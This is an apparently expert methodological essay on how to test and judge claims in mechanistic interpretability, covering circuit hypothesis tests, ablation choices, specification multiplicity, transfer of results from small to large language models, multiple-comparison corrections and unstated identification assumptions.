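Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six published circuits. They describe a circuit by its edges, the connections from one component to another. Two of the six circuits came from networks that researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known.

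The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores better than the full model on a prompt. The null hypothesis is that this share, θ, is close to one half:

|θ − 0.5| < 0.1

The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining model's scores with the full model's. Its null hypothesis is that the two lists of scores are statistically independent. The test statistic measures any kind of dependence between them, and the p-value is the share of random reshufflings of the scores that give a stronger dependence.

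The minimality test measures how much the circuit's score changes when the researcher removes one edge. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed were irrelevant, and removed edges from those paths. The null hypothesis for each edge is that it matters more than at least 90 per cent of the irrelevant edges. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, after correction for the number of edges tested, the circuit is not minimal.

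The circuit passes each of the three tests if the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, but it passes two easier tests, sufficiency and partial necessity, only if they reject the null. Sufficiency requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. Partial necessity requires that removing the circuit does more damage than removing at least 90 per cent of random circuits.

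| Test | The circuit passes if the null is | A small sample favours | Name-completion circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Retained | The circuit | Failed: it beat the model on 24% of prompts |
| Independence | Retained | The circuit | Failed (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | Retained | The circuit | Failed: about 20% of its edges could go with little effect |
| Sufficiency | Rejected | Failure | Passed, even against random circuits with 90% as many edges as the model |
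| Partial necessity | Rejected | Failure | Passed |

According to the caption of the paper's main results table, a tick means a rejected null, which would reverse the first three verdicts, but in the text and appendix a tick means a pass. The table also shows a circuit for completing Python documentation passing the minimality test, which conflicts with the appendix, where fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from irrelevant ones.

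The verdict can depend on the direction of the null hypothesis. In the equivalence test, a circuit passes unless the data reject the null. If it beats the model on 6 of 25 prompts, p = 0.074 and it passes. If it beats the model on 12 of 50 prompts, also 24 per cent, p is about 0.013 and it fails. In the sufficiency test, a circuit passes only if the data reject the null. A circuit that beats all of 20 random circuits still fails, because that would happen 12 per cent of the time if its true rate were 90 per cent. It needs at least 29 comparisons to have any chance of passing.

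The interval rule avoids this. Here the equivalence band for θ runs from 0.4 to 0.6. For 6 of 25, the interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.43, so the verdict is inconclusive. For 12 of 50, it runs from about 0.14 to 0.37, so equivalence is refuted. The researcher needs about 271 prompts to have a 90 per cent chance of showing equivalence at the 5 per cent level when θ is exactly one half.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the null, which makes the passes weaker evidence. For example, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence test with p = 0.669, which could mean that the scores are unrelated or that the test lacked power. The failures of the name-completion circuit are not weakened, because too little data cannot explain a rejection.

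The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails, while one that is far better on half and far worse on the other half passes. The independence test has a similar weakness. A circuit could pass it even if the rest of the model still did the task well without the circuit, as long as the scores of that remainder did not rise and fall with the full model's.

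Even the damage from removing a circuit is hard to interpret. When components were removed by replacing their outputs with values from altered prompts, removing the name-completion circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, perhaps because some of the circuit's components normally make the right answer less likely. This did not happen when the outputs were set to zero instead (zero ablation).

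### How the ablation changes the faithfulness score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, tested how far the 87 per cent depended on the method. They kept the circuit the same and changed one choice at a time:

| Change in method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use values from other prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not clearly so for edges |
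| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than where it comes second |
| Average the percentages for each prompt | Higher |

The last row involves only arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps on the same prompts are 3 and 1. The ratio of the average gaps is 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. The ratios for the individual prompts are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent.

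Some of the scores were above 100 per cent, which is no better than 100, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, including any uncertainty in its output. The most worrying result came from the test with edges and specific token positions, which is the closest to the original claim about the circuit. Its median score was well over 100 per cent. The circuit also matched the model much better on average than on individual prompts, where some scores reached tens of thousands of per cent.

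Miller and colleagues show that two methods can give different circuits without either being wrong. They used a tiny compiled transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information and makes the output worse, so the edge is part of the circuit under that method. Resample ablation leaves the information intact because positions are the same in every prompt, so the resulting circuit excludes the edge.

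An earlier study scored three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used resampling, and none recovered it fully. All three recovered the resampling circuit of the same network perfectly when they ablated edges.

### "Explanation Multiplicity"

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) also varied the search for the circuit. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts given the same model and tool would file compatible accounts.

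He registered seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation, and applied them to name completion in GPT-2 small:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to find the circuit | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4, for the five ablation methods that use one |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for its size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
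| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

This makes 18,480 combinations, or specifications. Every run with one of the objectives crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a claim. The same code turned each circuit into a claim about where its components mostly lie (early, middle or late layers) and how many there are (sparse, moderate or distributed).

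The specifications produced nine different claims. The most common, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 per cent of specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5 per cent. Two randomly chosen specifications produced different claims 73.2 per cent of the time (interval 72.5 to 73.8).

This flip rate follows directly from the shares. If a claim has a share p, two random specifications both give it with a probability of about p². Adding up the squares gives the chance that they agree, so

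flip rate ≈ 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₉²)

Here the squares are 0.169 for the most common claim, 0.081 for the second and 0.019 for the other seven together. They add up to 0.268 before rounding, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.732.

A flip rate therefore looks more alarming than the share of analysts who dissent. If 80 per cent of analysts gave one answer and the rest all gave another, 32 per cent of pairs would disagree. This means Mahale's rules can conflict. At his loosest tolerance, evidence is fit to file if the most common claim has a share of at least 80 per cent, but he sets the bar for instability at a flip rate of 20 per cent. A claim with a share of exactly 80 per cent would pass the first rule and count as unstable under the second. The data fall far short of both standards, so the conflict does not affect his verdict.

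Standardising the metric reduced the flip rate the most, but only to 59.4 per cent. Fixing the ablation method left it at 70.1 per cent, and fixing the seed made almost no difference.

### How much of the disagreement comes from size

The circuits contained between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.5 per cent. When he also removed size from the claim, so that only the layers could differ, the rate was 27.1 per cent (interval 25.5 to 28.6).

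That figure is an average that includes circuits so large that agreement was practically guaranteed. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, as did random sets of edges that large, because they touch every head and MLP in the model. Among smaller circuits of equal size, Mahale's figures imply a flip rate of about 45 per cent for claims that include size.

Circuit size also explains part of the contradiction between the two most common claims. "Early layers, distributed" almost certainly includes all 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges, while "late layers, sparse" describes small ones. Both claims could be true if the few strongest connections lie in late layers and a much larger supporting network lies mostly in early ones, although Mahale says that the claims contradict each other.

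Circuit size also distorts the measured overlap between circuits. The median pair shared only 4 per cent of the edges found in either circuit. But a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of only 0.1 per cent with it, and such pairs make up about 18 per cent of the total. Mahale lists three statistics that size distorted, but not this one.

Mahale also addresses the objection that different circuits may carry out the same computation. He cites a 2026 paper by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed and found structurally different circuits that performed the same computation. In Mahale's data, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3 per cent of prompts, barely more than their accuracies alone would produce (kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). He concludes that the circuits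 are not interchangeable.

However, the smallest circuits had an accuracy of only 51 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. Many of the 7,561 claims therefore describe circuits that can hardly do the task, and a careful analyst would not make them. Under one metric, comprehensiveness, 3,947 of 3,960 specifications passed, producing 52 per cent of the claims, while most specifications failed under each of the other three. Requiring circuits to perform well on new prompts would probably have removed much of the disagreement, but the analysis would have to be rerun to find out how much.

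The circuits are also not arbitrary, since they disagreed less than random sets of edges of the same size did (27.5 per cent compared with 42.3 per cent). The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M.

### What the disagreement refutes

The results refute the assumption that one published specification is enough to establish where a model performs a task. An analyst who reports "early layers" from a single run cannot know whether another reasonable run would have yielded "late layers".

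They do not refute the existence of a mechanism, because the compiled transformer has a known algorithm and still yields two different circuits under two ablation methods. Some evidence for the name-completion circuit needs no ablation. *Interpretability in the Wild* used the weights of the three Name Movers to calculate what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This supports the claim that these heads copy names, regardless of which layers a search algorithm selects.

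The 41.1 per cent figure depends on which options Mahale included, so it is not the probability that the most common claim is true. Adding three more metrics similar to comprehensiveness would change the figure, and counting the specifications that found no circuit would reduce it to 19.6 per cent.

A defender of circuit research could reply that some settings are better justified than others, so counting verdicts across all of them is meaningless. Miller and colleagues partly agree. They argue that a researcher who defines a circuit by its edges should ablate edges, and that one who specifies token positions should keep to those positions when ablating. They also think the ablation method should depend on the question. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that only has to choose between names. Mahale's criterion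 was that an option appears in published code, but that does not make the option suitable for a particular claim.

The reply is right, but it doesn't justify a claim based on one specification. Several choices, such as the size threshold, often have no clearly correct option. Analysts also have to justify their settings before they see the results, because otherwise they have all the freedom that Mahale measured.

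### A rule for verdicts across specifications

A claim that names its settings needs a verdict only for those settings. A claim that names none implies that the result holds under any reasonable choice, and a researcher can test it as follows:

1. State the question, and list the settings that suit it, with a reason for every option left out.
2. Require each circuit to perform the task on new prompts. Count a specification that fails this gate, or finds no circuit, as inconclusive instead of dropping it.
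3. Apply the interval and margin to each specification separately.
4. Call the general claim supported if at least 90 per cent of the specifications support it, refuted if more than 10 per cent refute it, and inconclusive otherwise.

The two conditions in the last step cannot both hold. The 90 per cent is a convention, and the researcher should fix it in advance. Demanding unanimity would be too strict, since with many specifications a few will fail by chance. With 40 specifications, the rule works like this:

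| Support | Refute | Inconclusive | General claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 2 | Supported |
| 30 | 2 | 8 | Inconclusive, because more data could bring the support to 38 |
| 24 | 16 | 0 | Refuted, though it may hold under particular settings |

In the third case, the researcher should look for the choice that separates the 24 from the 16. If all 24 used mean ablation and all 16 used zero ablation, the researcher can replace the vague claim with two precise ones, one for each type of ablation.

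Mahale's specifications produced labels without intervals, so the rule applies to them only roughly. Early layers had 47.9 per cent of the claims, late layers 43.6 per cent and middle layers 8.5 per cent. If each label counts against the other two, the data refute the general claim for all three locations.

The claim that the name-completion circuit accounts for at least 80 per cent of the logit gap can be supported or refuted, depending on the test settings. In the original test, the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages and got 87 per cent, which favours the claim. Variengien let the signal travel only along the proposed paths and got 50 per cent, which refutes it. The claim therefore needs to specify its settings to have a single verdict.

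## What a result in a small model says about larger ones

A claim about a mechanism has to specify the model as well as the test settings. For example, Huang found damage specific to copying in DistilGPT2, but the same test was inconclusive in GPT-2 small.

Researchers still have good reasons to start with small networks. The experiments take less compute, so they can use more prompts and more training runs. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) add that methods for finding circuits become less reliable as models grow, and that most circuit studies use models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

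For research on training, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recommends comparing model designs at a small size and scaling up the best one, because training loss changes predictably with size. There is no comparable law for mechanisms. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that interpretability lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. A small-model result is therefore best used to decide what to test on larger models.

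### The screen as a diagnostic test

A screen works like a medical test, so the meaning of a pass depends on how common true hypotheses are. In an invented example, researchers have 1,000 hypotheses about a large model, and 100 of them are true there. A screen on a small model passes 80 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the rest:

| Screen result | True in the large model | False in the large model | Total |
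|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80 | 270 | 350 |
| Fail | 20 | 630 | 650 |

A hypothesis that passes has an 80 in 350 chance of being true in the large model, or about 23 per cent. One that fails has a 20 in 650 chance, or about 3 per cent. If b is the share of hypotheses that are true in the large model, and s and f are again the chances that the test passes a true one and a false one, then

probability after a pass = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

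The table shows how both probabilities change with the quality of the screen. For a failure, 1 − s and 1 − f replace s and f.

| True beforehand (b) | True ones passed (s) | False ones passed (f) | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| 10% | 95% | 30% | 26% | 1% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% | 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
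| 50% | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |

When most hypotheses are false, reducing false passes is the best way to make a pass more informative. The screen in the fifth row passes true and false hypotheses equally often, so its results give no evidence about whether a hypothesis is true.

Collecting more data on the small model would hardly help. Suppose that 82 per cent of the hypotheses that are true of the large model are also true of the small one, as are 28 per cent of those that are false of the large model. If a test is right about the small model 96 per cent of the time, roughly 80 per cent of the hypotheses that are true of the large model will pass it, and roughly 30 per cent of the false ones, as in the example. A test that was always right about the small model would raise the probability that a passing hypothesis is true of the large model only from 23 to 25 per cent. Most of the uncertainty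 is about whether the two models work in the same way, so a verdict of "supported" for the small model still leaves the claim about the large one inconclusive.

The screen can still be worth running. Suppose a test takes 1 unit of work on the small model and 20 on the large one, and the large-model test makes no mistakes. Testing all 1,000 hypotheses on the large model takes 20,000 units, or 200 for each true hypothesis found. Screening first takes 8,000 units and finds 80 true hypotheses, or 100 units for each, but discards the other 20 true ones. To estimate s and f for a real screen, a researcher would also have to test some of the hypotheses that fail the screen on the large model.

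### True claims that a small model would reject

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, provide a real example of a screen that would have failed. In 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, they used 50 labelled questions to compute a correctness direction, which points from the activations for wrong answers to those for right ones. They then picked the candidate answer that lay furthest along this direction, and compared the accuracy with that of picking the answer the model itself found most probable. They used two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table shows accuracy without and with the direction for four of the models:

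| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37% → 34% | 30% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% → 49% | 29% → 66% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% → 65% | 39% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% → 93% | 45% → 84% |

Armstrong and colleagues required a gain of at least 5 points. On ARC, the two smallest models fell short of this threshold, but the nine larger ones gained between 12 and 35 points. A researcher who first tested the idea on only the two smallest models would have dropped a claim that holds in every larger model tested. On TruthfulQA, the same initial test would have given the right answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 4 points on 500 ARC questions, which is so close to the threshold that the result is probably inconclusive even for that model.

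Ablations can mislead in the same way because self-repair changes with size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* applied the same ablation to six models. The table compares the direct effect of the removed parts with the net damage left after self-repair, both in logits:

| Parameters | Direct effect | Net damage |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 |
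| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 |

The removed parts contributed about the same amount in every model. In the three smaller models, the rest of the network compensated for slightly more than the whole loss, while in the three larger ones it compensated for a third to a half. A screen based only on net damage in a small model would have rejected parts whose removal clearly harms larger models. Measuring the direct effect as well would have prevented this. With only one model of each size, though, the drop in compensation between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters may be due to those particular models rather than their size.

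### Searching many places at once

Cheap experiments also encourage wide searches, which produce false passes. If each of m independent places has a chance γ of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) sets out, is

1 − (1 − γ)^m

If the false-positive rate γ is 5 per cent and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small passes by luck is 99.9 per cent. In a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features, about 800 would pass by luck.

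The control needs as many candidates as the search of the model. Suppose a researcher searches 400,000 neurons for the one most closely linked to a programming idiom, and compares it with the best of 500 random directions. If the neurons are no more meaningful than the random directions, the best of all 400,500 candidates will be a neuron 99.9 per cent of the time. A fair control would be the best of 400,000 random directions.

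*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) shows how to correct for a search. It looked for the best of 1,089 places in a language model at which to read demographic identity, and checked the winner in three ways:

- It shuffled the labels many times, recorded the best score over all 1,089 places each time, and compared the real best score with these.
- It chose the place using three prompt templates and scored it on a fourth.
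- It chose the place using half the data and scored it on the other half, and repeated this 200 times.

If the 1,089 places were independent, the highest-scoring place would have to score about 3.9 standard errors above zero to keep the risk of a false discovery at 5 per cent, compared with 1.645 for a single place. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so the correct threshold is lower. Shuffling gives this threshold automatically, because the shuffled scores are still similar between neighbouring layers. The paper's main results are the scores on data not used to choose the place.

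When a search is meant to return many features instead of one, researchers can limit the share of false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives each feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy that resembles it statistically but has no connection of its own to the label, and accepts features that outperform their copies by a large enough margin. It accepted 129 features at a false discovery rate of 10 per cent. The paper suggests reporting that at most 10 per cent of the 129 are false, but the guarantee applies to the average over many such searches, not to this particular list.

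A selection step should not count as a test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* took the 150 most strongly labelled features from each of four sets for its removal test. All 150 cleared the threshold, but the paper does not report this as a result because between 605 and 1,453 features in each set did. An earlier ranking had returned features linked to words that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the test text, too few for an experiment.

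A method that uses no information from the model can still pass a test when one answer is very common. Suppose a researcher sets a passing score of 85 out of 100, then predicts people's native languages from a small model's activations and gets 90 right. If 89 of the 100 people are native French speakers, guessing "French" every time would also pass. The researcher should report the improvement over always guessing the most common answer, which here is one more correct answer.

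### What counts as the same mechanism

A hypothesis about head N in GPT-2 small can't be tested directly on GPT-2 XL, because none of the larger model's 1,200 heads is head N. The researcher has to say what would count as the same mechanism there. Trott lists five possibilities:

- function: some head in the other model does the same job
- position: it lies at a similar depth
- development: it appears at a similar point in training
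- relation: it works with the same kinds of components
- configuration: it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations

Trott tested when heads that attend to the previous token develop and where in the network they appear. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, training each size nine times with different random seeds. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all 36 networks explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's attention. In larger models the heads appeared somewhat earlier and focused more sharply. Their position varied much more between seeds and sizes. Results from a small Pythia model therefore predict when such heads form in a larger one much better than they predict where. Trott measured only what the heads attend to, which he notes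 is not enough to establish what they do.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) looked for the heads behind name completion in three sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Pythia. In all three Qwen models, ablating a single head was enough to cut performance on the task by 80 per cent, while the Pythia models required ablating between two and five. In Pythia, the most important head moved from layer 8 to 12 to 16 as the models grew. A small Qwen model would therefore have been a good guide to how many heads matter in larger Qwen models, but not in Pythia models. The paper attributes the difference to the way Qwen's attention heads share some of their computations, but the cause is still uncertain because the two families also differ in their training data and in many other ways.

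Models of similar size can differ too. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models with about 1 billion parameters and found that their circuits did not correspond. It argues that if this is also true of the largest models, each will need its own screens.

Sometimes a small model's results predict the overall rate of an effect in a larger model but not which cases it will affect. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested models with 25 million and 1 billion parameters on artificial worlds in which one variable causes another. In some worlds, the model's answers moved in the opposite direction to the true effect. The larger model made this error in 14 of 44 worlds when its context mixed different types of evidence, compared with 3 of 50 in a control condition. But it did so in only 6 of the 17 worlds where the small model had made the error, close to the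 5.4 expected by chance. The worlds' scores had a rank correlation of 0.08 between the two sizes, compared with 0.87 between seeds of the small model.

### Two studies that moved up in size

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher predicts how new networks will behave, intervenes on the mechanism, and tests, without adjusting any settings, whether the claim holds under new conditions. Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. The claim concerned dimensions of this memory that do not change with the input.

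On 300 newly trained networks, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.97. At the threshold chosen in advance, 97.8 per cent of the positive predictions were right, and they identified 92.0 per cent of the true cases. Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their pre-registered thresholds, which lets readers estimate how much luck could explain. If all 15 were false and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, two or more would pass about 17 per cent of the time.

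The later stages are much harder to attribute to luck. Editing the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. If the 160 tests were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate starts at about 98 per cent. These results strongly support the claim about Elman networks but provide little evidence about transformers, which have a different design.

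*Polymorphism Is Rotation* made a larger jump. It began with a two-layer transformer of about 104,000 parameters that reads sequences of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested and whether they are valid. The paper set four numerical bars for a full account of this network, then applied the account to four more networks trained from different seeds:

| Bar | Original network | Four other networks |
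|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174, a near miss | Three pass, one near miss |
| Weights: squared difference below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298, all fail |
| Patching: predicted and measured effects correlate above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
| Ablation: the same | 0.9997 | The same measurement as for patching |

Only the behaviour criterion really tested the account of the original network. The account was a rewritten version of that network, so it met the other criteria automatically, as the paper acknowledges. Its detailed description of the weights and components did not fit the other four networks, even though they were the same size and behaved almost identically to the original.

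To explain this, the paper proposes that networks trained from different seeds compute the same thing in rotated coordinates. It reports tests of this idea on the small networks and on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has nearly 700 times as many parameters. The main test was to train a sparse autoencoder on one network and use it to reconstruct another's activations. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

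| Claim | Small networks | Pythia-70m | Survived the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder fails on another network | Below 0 at every internal site | Below 0 from the third layer onwards | Yes |
| One rotation repairs it | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 | Yes |
| After rotation, features are active on the same inputs | Correlation of 0.27 to 0.74 | Correlation of 0.25 to 0.44 | Only partly |
| Steering vectors transfer in three different ways | Yes | All three behaved in the same way | No |

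The steering result may have changed because of weight sharing rather than size. The small networks in that test used the same weights for input and output, while the Pythia networks used separate ones. The paper also includes small networks trained without shared weights, so repeating the steering test on those would separate the effect of weight sharing from the effect of size.

The repaired scores are also weaker evidence for shared features than they look. In the small networks, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so a score of 0.98 could come largely from matching those statistics. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the finding that most features in Pythia had a close match in the other network's autoencoder before any rotation, with an average cosine above 0.9 (1 means the same direction). After a random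 rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 features should typically be around 0.16. The autoencoders may have started training from the same random values, which would make them look alike, and training them from different values would test this. The evidence supports the claim that a rotation improves reconstruction at both sizes, but is inconclusive about whether the networks share individual features.

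### Carrying a result to a larger model

Armstrong and colleagues provide the best evidence that results can transfer between sizes. They ran the same unlabelled prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from the activations of one, the source, to those of the other, the target. They then carried a direction from the source to the target and compared it with the target's own direction:

recovery = (effect of carried direction − baseline) / (effect of own direction − baseline)

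The table gives the average recovery of the correctness direction's gain in accuracy, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% (−23 to 46) | 77% (69 to 85) |
| The same plus unlabelled candidate answers from both benchmarks | 88% (66 to 101) | 98% (97 to 100) |
| Mathematics problems only | −66% (−95 to −34) | 15% (3 to 24) |
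| Control: random direction, ordinary questions | −149% (−185 to −116) | −3% (−13 to 5) |

A researcher who had used only ordinary questions might have wrongly concluded that the ARC direction is specific to each model, when the problem was in the map. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers, and the correctness direction works on activations for a question followed by an answer.

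Source size mattered for ARC even with the better map. The two smallest sources recovered between −25 and 89 per cent, depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86 per cent. Size made no clear difference for TruthfulQA or for a direction that makes models refuse requests, which Armstrong and colleagues tested by steering. The refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B worked as well in Llama-3.1-70B as the larger model's own.

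These results do not make a small-model screen reliable. A screen has to predict whether the target model has a useful direction, but the 88 per cent recovery applies only to targets already known to have one. Recovery is undefined for the rest, which excluded two of the 11 models on ARC. Armstrong and colleagues also used the correctness direction only to score answers, so the ARC and TruthfulQA results are evidence that correctness can be decoded, but not that the direction has a causal role.

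Circuits have been harder to transfer from small models to larger ones. Shao and colleagues scored the importance of each component in a small model and trained a map that turns these scores into a predicted circuit in a larger one. They measured the predicted circuit's faithfulness to the larger model, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions. The last column is calculated from the others. Unlike the published recovery, it subtracts the score of an untrained map.

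| Models | Untrained map | Trained map | Direct search in the larger model | Published recovery | Recovery above the untrained map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
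| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

An untrained map would score about 25 per cent on the published measure, which accounts for most of the apparent recovery in Qwen. The 103 per cent for Llama is also less impressive than it sounds, because the direct search did poorly in the 3B model and the published figures use the best result from up to three ways of training the map. The small model did contribute something, since the result for Llama 1B to 3B fell to 0.27 when Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's importance scores.

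### What a screen report should state

Readers can judge a screen only if they know what it covered and what the researcher planned to do with each result. For a claim about name-copying heads, a report could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Pythia-70m, one set of name prompts, mean ablation of single heads |
| Claim about larger models | Some head copies names, at any depth |
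| Seeds | All nine public training runs, with the result for each |
| Hypotheses tried | 48 heads on three tasks, including the two tasks later dropped |
| Control | The best result from an equally wide search with shuffled labels |
| Condition for promotion | Whole interval above the margin on new prompts in at least eight of nine runs |
| Condition for abandonment | Whole interval below the margin in at least eight of nine runs, for both direct effect and net damage |
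| Verdict on larger models | Inconclusive until tested there |

Testing only a few seeds weakens even a claim about other networks of the same size. If an effect appears in the only network tested, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such networks that have it runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. If it appears in nine out of nine, the interval runs from 66 to 100 per cent.

A false hypothesis will eventually pass if it can be retested without limit. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small code models repair their mistakes, allowed each unplanned finding to be promoted only once to a new pre-registered test, which used newly generated outputs. Two unplanned comparisons had p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020, which would have stayed below 0.05 after correction for all ten possible comparisons, but the study still treated them only as reasons to run a new test.

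A researcher should also usually promote more than the top candidate. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) compared ways of training small models in runs of increasing length. The reference configuration in its final 12-hour runs had not been the best on average after 10 minutes, so promoting only the early winner could have eliminated it. The study also stopped work on a configuration that needed less compute when it missed a criterion fixed in advance, instead of extending the run to 24 hours. It reported only the missed criterion and did not conclude that smaller models cannot win. Likewise, a researcher who abandons a mechanistic hypothesis after it misses a criterion should report only that, because they have not refuted the hypothesis in larger models.

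## Judging published claims

The rules so far assume that the researcher wrote down the failure condition before the test. Many published claims have no such condition, so a reader who wants a verdict has to supply one after seeing the result, and can easily choose a threshold that favours one side. For example, the name-completion circuit's score of 87 per cent is above a threshold of 80 per cent and below one of 90, and neither threshold was registered. A reader can reduce this problem by basing the threshold on the claim's practical purpose, or by giving the verdict at several thresholds. A retrospective verdict is still weaker than a registered one, and the reader should label it as retrospective.

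### Assumptions that authors leave out

Suppose that patching head N restores the right name. Concluding that head N normally supplies the name requires assuming that the patch did not open a dormant route to the answer. Economists call this an identification assumption. The measured effect establishes the causal claim only if the assumption holds. Econometrics papers are expected to state these assumptions, and *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that interpretability papers should too.

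They audited ten papers, including *Interpretability in the Wild* and two of Anthropic's papers on sparse autoencoders. They picked the papers deliberately to cover work on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to a simpler causal model. A single coder answered four questions about each paper:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
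| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 0 | 2 make the claim without the basis | 8 only imply a causal claim |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a section of their own | 6 | 4 |
| Does the paper include a test that could falsify the claim? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does a performance measure stand in for the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last row describes Lin and Liu's main complaint. A faithfulness score, for instance, shows that a circuit does well on one test, but not that the model relies on that circuit. The two papers that distinguished these questions both criticised such measures. In one, Makelov and colleagues (2024) patched a direction that seemed to carry a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it produced the same change, so the experiment could not show that the feature's direction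 was responsible.

Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the omission is. Even in a random sample, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with up to 31 per cent of papers having one. The audit also lists 10 heads instead of 26 for the name-completion circuit, an error that a second coder might have caught.

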